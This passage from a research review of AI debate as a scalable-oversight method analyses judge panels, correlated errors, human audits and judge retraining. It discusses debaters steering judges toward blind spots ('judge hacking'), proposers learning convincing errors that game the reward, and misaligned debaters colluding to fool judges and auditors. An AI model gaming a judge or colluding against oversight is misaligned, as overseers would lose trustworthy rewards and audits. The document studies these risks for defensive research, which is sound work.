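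Several results fit this pattern. When nothing was hidden from the judges in the 2024 study, debate hurt the weakest and strongest judges, and only GPT-3.5 showed a significant gain. Among the Qwen programming judges, the 4B model gained nothing, the 35B model gained a lot, and the 122B model gained a little, although the comparison is imperfect because the 4B model judged different debates. Wells and colleagues also found that debate outperformed a lone proposer only with the weaker of their judges, but they used one random seed.

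Elasky and colleagues' pairs don't follow the predicted curve if the gap means the difference in problem-solving ability. Debate helped at gaps of 8.5, 31.7 and 50 points but not at 8.7 or 13.2. The largest gaps were on puzzles and the others on programming, so the task could explain some of this. The mismatch is clearer when information is hidden from the judge. Debate helped when Gemini Pro 1.5 was both judge and debater and the judge couldn't see the article, and Khan and colleagues' strongest judge was the most accurate. These judges were no weaker than the debaters in general ability, but they still needed the debaters' information.

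Carro and colleagues' results don't settle the matter either, since debate helped GPT-5.2 but none of the small models they tested.

The hypothesis therefore works better as a claim about the critic's lead over the judge, and the judge's ability to use that lead, than as advice about model sizes. Both can change during training. In the runs by Kenton and colleagues, the proposer soon overtook the judge. Even if a judge were chosen so that the gap in ability between it and the debaters was ideal at the start, that gap wouldn't stay the same.

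### Why a person is not simply a weaker model

How well people judge compared with models varies. People did better than GPT-4-Turbo on hidden stories but much worse than newer models on science and technology questions. A small model might match a person's average score on either task and still make different mistakes.

Most of the judges in these experiments were also much like the debaters. Kenton and colleagues note that their judge and proposer had similar designs and training data, and that the gap between people and a much more capable AI system could cause different kinds of failure. A judge from the debaters' own model family may miss the same errors they do and may favour familiar writing. In 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues noticed that Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than expected given its abilities, and suspected that the judges preferred text from their own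 family.

If developers use each generation of models to judge the next, experiments with two related models may resemble future practice fairly well. They are less informative about the first step, when people have to decide whether to trust a model as a judge.

Researchers could apply Elasky and colleagues' test to people by asking them to classify solutions without help, comparing their accuracy with the critic's, and then observing whether they check the critic's claims. Carro and colleagues measured their participants' accuracy before a debate, but their debaters defended assigned answers, so the study had no critic's own assessment to compare with the participants' verdicts.

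## Panels, human audits and retraining the judge

Developers who cannot trust any one judge can combine several, have people check a sample of the verdicts, or keep retraining the judge as the debaters change. These remedies address different errors, and none reliably removes a mistake that every judge makes.

### How much a panel averages out

Suppose each of *K* judges is wrong with probability *e*, and any two judges' errors have correlation *r*. If *r* is 0, one judge's mistake gives no clue about whether another judge also made one. If *r* is 1, they always go wrong together. The share of the panel that is wrong then varies between debates with variance

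$$\frac{1}{K}\,e(1-e)\,\big[1+(K-1)\,r\big]$$

| Error correlation *r* | Variance with seven judges, compared with one | Variance with unlimited judges, compared with one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 74% | 70% |
| 0.95 | 96% | 95% |

At a correlation of 0.95, seven judges reduce the variance by only about 4%, for seven times the cost of one.

The correlations in the last two rows are close to those that Yang and colleagues measured for repeated votes from MiniMax and Qwen3 judges. Going from one vote to five raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest judge, only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their judges' errors had been independent.

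Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, used the variance formula to explain a similar result. They tested every panel of three drawn from the five best of 16 small judge models. The best panel was 89.61% accurate and the best single judge 89.55%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The judges could see a reference answer, which makes the task easier than judging a debate, but the top judges still shared most of their mistakes.

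### Why different judges help more than extra votes

In training, random errors by the judge mostly slow learning. The judge's average acceptance rate for each kind of answer matters more, and extra votes from the same judge don't change that average.

Adding different judges can change which answers training favours. In the earlier worked example, the judge accepted 90% of correct answers and 99% of convincing errors, so training eventually favoured the errors. Suppose two new judges join that judge on a panel. They accept correct answers at the same rate but only 10% of those errors. If the reward is the share of votes, convincing errors now earn 0.40 on average and correct answers earn 0.90. The proposer would have to find a wrong answer that fools nearly the whole panel to earn more than it would with a correct one.

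A panel's result also depends on how its votes are combined. Majority voting exaggerates whichever verdict is more common, even when it is wrong. If seven independent judges each have a 70% chance of accepting a certain wrong answer, that answer gets 70% of the votes on average but wins a majority 87% of the time.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue for diverse juries in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. According to Carro and colleagues, the argument is that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a jury whose members make different errors may reduce this risk. The judge's average accuracy matters less here than the worst claim a debater can steer the judge toward. A recursive debate breaks a claim into smaller and smaller ones, which may give a dishonest debater many routes to choose from.

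Suppose a judge always gets a particular 1% of small claims wrong, and a dishonest debater can choose among 100 routes that end at different claims. If these blind spots fall at random, there is a 63% chance that at least one route ends in one. A majority vote among three judges with unrelated blind spots lowers the chance to 3%. If the three judges share half their blind spots, the chance is about 40%, and adding more judges with the same shared blind spots can't bring it below 39%.

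### Panels of people

Carro and colleagues tested panels on the science and technology debates described earlier. They combined individual human verdicts into group decisions by simple majority and by a vote weighted by each person's stated confidence. No new participants took part in this analysis.

| Human group decision | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
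| Confidence-weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both improvements were statistically significant (*p* = 0.028), but most of the increase came from the debate rather than the voting. After the debate, the people whose verdicts were grouped were right 61.3% of the time individually, so a majority vote added about 1 point and a weighted vote about 4. Judging by the percentages, there were only about 72 groups, so chance could explain both gains from voting.

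Some evidence suggests that weighting judgments by confidence would help. People who reported a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 after the debate were right 74% of the time. The UK's AI Security Institute lists confidence weighting as an open research problem. Weighting could mean discounting a person's less confident choices, or people whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

Discussing the debate did not clearly improve people's accuracy. Some participants talked in small groups for up to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Others deliberated with two language models, each assigned to argue for one of the answers. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not significant.

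### Panels of models

For the model panels, Carro and colleagues assigned each judge a true or false belief about the topic. Every panel had a one-vote majority, for the true belief in half the panels and for the false belief in the other half. Judges that mostly stick to their assigned beliefs will score about 50% under this design, so the low scores below aren't estimates of how well an ordinary panel would do.

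Debate did not significantly improve the accuracy of any model panel. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy went from 50.5% to 53.8% under majority voting and from 52.5% to 55.3% under weighted voting. Panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three under any of the methods tested at both sizes.

Requiring the three copies to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (*p* = 0.022), mainly because panels that started with a majority for the true belief abandoned correct answers during deliberation. Judges in the minority changed their answer 53.8% of the time and judges in the majority 5.1%, so the discussion mostly moved judges toward the majority view.

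When judges did not have to reach consensus, deliberation clearly helped only a diverse panel of seven judges from five different models. Their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% (*p* = 0.006), while the accuracy of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In the diverse panel, minority judges with the wrong answer switched 27.8% of the time, compared with 11.1% for those with the right answer. In the panel of copies, minority judges with the right answer switched more often than those with the wrong one.

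These results fit the case for diverse juries, but they don't test it directly. The diverse judges also had different demographic personas, so it is unclear whether the models or the personas made the difference. Carro and colleagues did not try plain voting with diverse panels, which would be the simplest version to use in training. Their debaters also defended assigned statements and could not search for a claim the panel would get wrong.

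Other experiments suggest caution about letting model judges confer. When Laddha and colleagues had three judges criticise one another's verdicts, every group was less accurate than its best member alone. Yang and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B gained 24.3 points when it argued with the much stronger GLM-5.1, but the pair's final accuracy of 89.7% was no better than GLM-5.1's 90.0% alone.

### How many debates an audit needs

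In a human audit, people re-judge a random sample of debates without seeing the judge model's verdicts, and researchers measure how often the people and the model agree. Researchers would need to run an audit before training and repeat it at several checkpoints (saved copies of the debaters from different points in training), because the judge's MCC fell as the debaters learned in the 2026 training runs by Kenton and colleagues. The first audit can also check whether the critic is a better classifier than the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims, which are the two conditions from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.

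Suppose people agree with the judge in 85% of debates at the first checkpoint, and researchers want to notice if agreement falls to 80%. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of debates at each checkpoint is

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\frac{0.85 \times 0.15 + 0.80 \times 0.20}{(0.85 - 0.80)^2} \approx 900$$

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm risk and the 0.84 from the desired chance of detection. At the earlier estimate of 15 minutes and $4.50 per verdict, each checkpoint takes 225 hours of judging and costs about $4,050. Ten checkpoints need 9,000 verdicts, about 7% of the 128,000 in the earlier training-run estimate.

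Several choices change this number:

- A large initial audit that fixes the 85% figure precisely would reduce each later one to about 430 debates.
- Nine later checkpoints mean nine chances of a false alarm. A stricter threshold of 0.5% for each comparison raises the requirement to about 1,500.
- A fall from 85% to 70% takes only about 120 debates to detect, so even a small audit would probably catch a collapse.

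Rare tricks are harder to find. A sample of 900 debates has a 95% chance of including a trick that appears in one debate out of 300, but one odd verdict won't visibly change the agreement rate, and the auditor may not recognise the trick. Researchers could also closely read a second sample of debates in which the judge was unusually confident or the reward unusually high. They would have to exclude that sample from the agreement rate because it isn't representative.

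An audit also depends on good records. Yang and colleagues recommend saving the judge's raw output, each intermediate vote and whether the program could read the verdict. Without these records, an auditor can't tell whether a fall in agreement came from a formatting error or a persuasive debater.

Simple automatic checks can help researchers decide when to run an extra audit, but they can't replace one. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, its responses became shorter during training in all three formats they tried, including the one in which answer accuracy held up best. A check for shorter responses would therefore have flagged both good and bad runs.

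### Errors that people share with the judge

A human audit measures how often people agree with the judge, but they can agree on a wrong verdict. During training, agreement can therefore rise while the judge's accuracy falls.

In the earlier worked example, heavy training raised convincing errors from 2% of answers to 75% and lowered answer accuracy from 60% to 25%. If the auditors accepted each kind of answer as often as the judge did, and their remaining errors were unrelated to the judge's, agreement would rise from 82% to 94% because both would accept nearly all of the convincing errors. Researchers who relied on the audit would conclude that the judge had improved. If the auditors accepted only 10% of the convincing errors, agreement would fall from 81% to 29%, and the problem would be obvious.

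Real audits would fall between these extremes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that alignment research done by AI agents will contain errors that reviewers don't detect, because many of the tasks have no clear criteria for success and human judgement of them is systematically flawed. Auditors may also become less accurate as training goes on, since Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that ordinary RLHF made people worse at spotting wrong answers.

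Adding auditors of the same kind wouldn't help, for the same reason that adding copies of a judge doesn't, but better-equipped auditors might. Because an audit covers only a small share of debates, researchers can give auditors resources that the judge lacks, such as the full story in a QuALITY debate, specialist training or several hours per question. They can also mix in questions with known answers to measure accuracy directly. But a proposer may behave differently on questions that resemble a test, and the questions with known answers may not be the ones where people's intuitions mislead them.

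Another approach is to change the debate so that it can tolerate some human mistakes. UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes an ideal procedure, *M*, that splits a question into a tree of smaller ones and asks people to answer the ones at the ends of the branches. *M* is too large to run in full, so debate is used to skip most of the steps. If people answer some of these small questions wrongly, a debate can reproduce *M*'s result perfectly and still give the wrong answer. The aim is a protocol that still works when a small fraction of the human answers are wrong and nobody knows which. UK AISI presents this as only a partial remedy.

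### Retraining on current debates

Researchers can use the disagreements found in an audit to correct the judge model. People judge debates from the current debaters, researchers add those verdicts to the judge's original training data, and the retrained judge then assigns the rewards. This should correct errors that people don't make, such as accepting an invented quotation that any careful reader would check.

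Retraining the judge changes the standard that the debaters are trained to meet. An argument that scored 0.8 last week may score 0.5 today, so a falling reward could mean that the debaters are getting worse or that the judge is getting stricter. Researchers can distinguish the two by scoring a fixed set of old debates with every version of the judge.

The debaters also start each stage with habits learned from the previous judge. How long those habits last depends on the reference model, the version the training penalty keeps the proposer close to. In the worked example, suppose retraining lowers the judge's acceptance rate for convincing errors from 99% to 85%, just below the 90% rate for correct answers, and the penalty *b* stays at 0.02.

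| Reference model after the judge's update | Best policy's answer accuracy |
|---|---|
| The proposer from before any training | 99.7% |
| The proposer trained against the old judge | 80% |

With the original model as the reference, the best policy under the new judge is the same as if the old judge had never existed. With the newer reference, convincing errors start at 75% of answers, and the new judge's preference for correct answers is too small to remove all the errors in one stage. However, the penalty for moving away from the original model also pulls the proposer away from useful skills it has learned since.

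Retraining the judge can also make old tricks work again. A judge that learns mostly from the latest debates may forget how to handle earlier ones, and Singh and colleagues found that most judges trained on newer models' responses did worse on older models' responses. Keeping earlier debates in the training data should reduce this risk. Retraining can also overcorrect. If people reject many emphatic but baseless critiques, the judge may learn to distrust emphatic critiques in general, including those that identify a real mistake.

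Live human judging is slow, which also limits how well a retrained judge can keep up with changes in the debaters. Thirty people would need seven and a half hours to judge 900 debates. In that time, the debaters would be updated 45 times at the earlier rate of one update every ten minutes. Researchers could retrain the judge more often by using fewer verdicts each time, but the corrections would be noisier.

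There is little direct evidence about retraining the judge on human verdicts. Anthropic retrained its judge with answer keys in a 2023 experiment. In later experiments, Arnesen and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues, and Wells and colleagues left the judge unchanged while they trained the debaters.

Retraining on human verdicts can make a judge worse. If a new trick fools people but not the judge, retraining will lead the judge to accept it.

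### Who should judge?

Researchers disagree about whether people should supply the verdicts. Sam Bowman took the traditional view that they should. In his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, he described a plan for a human judge to answer each two-choice question after hearing the debate.

Rohin Shah, a co-author of the 2024 comparison of weak judges by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, said that year that his team was training models to imitate human judges mainly because this made research faster. He expected people to do the judging when developers aligned a real system, though he could imagine using model judges instead, but only after much more validation.

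By 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind expected current AI systems to supply the rewards for training the next generation, partly because live human judging would be too slow. People would write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the protocol.

The two positions overlap, since Shah allowed for model judges and Kenton and colleagues keep people in charge of the protocol. They differ on how much validation a model judge needs before it is used. Kenton and colleagues checked their judge against known answers in competition mathematics, which is more reliable than checking it against people. But developers can already train on such problems with the answer key, and the team leaves tasks without clear answers to future work. Nobody has yet shown that a model judge stays accurate on those tasks while debaters train against it.

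Carro and colleagues are more cautious about removing people. Debate improved human judgement but gave mixed results for models, so they warn against assuming that its benefits carry over to fully automated training. In their data, however, the commercial models without assigned beliefs were more accurate than people both before and after debate, which complicates the warning.

Moving people from judging to auditing also assumes that the debaters are competing. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that already misaligned AI systems could cooperate to fool the judge. They propose starting with models that aren't misaligned enough to do this and training them in a way that discourages it. If the debaters did cooperate, auditors would have to look for objections that the critic could have raised but didn't, which is harder than deciding whether the objections in the transcript are sound.

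Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue in *AI alignment is a human problem* that the speed, scale and opacity of AI systems make them hard for people to supervise. An audit reduces the number of cases people must read but does not shorten each case. At the earlier estimate of 50 hours to read a million tokens, auditing 900 attempts of that length in full would take 45,000 hours per checkpoint. Auditors would have to use the debate to decide which parts to read, and a debater who had learned to mislead the judge could mislead them in the same way.
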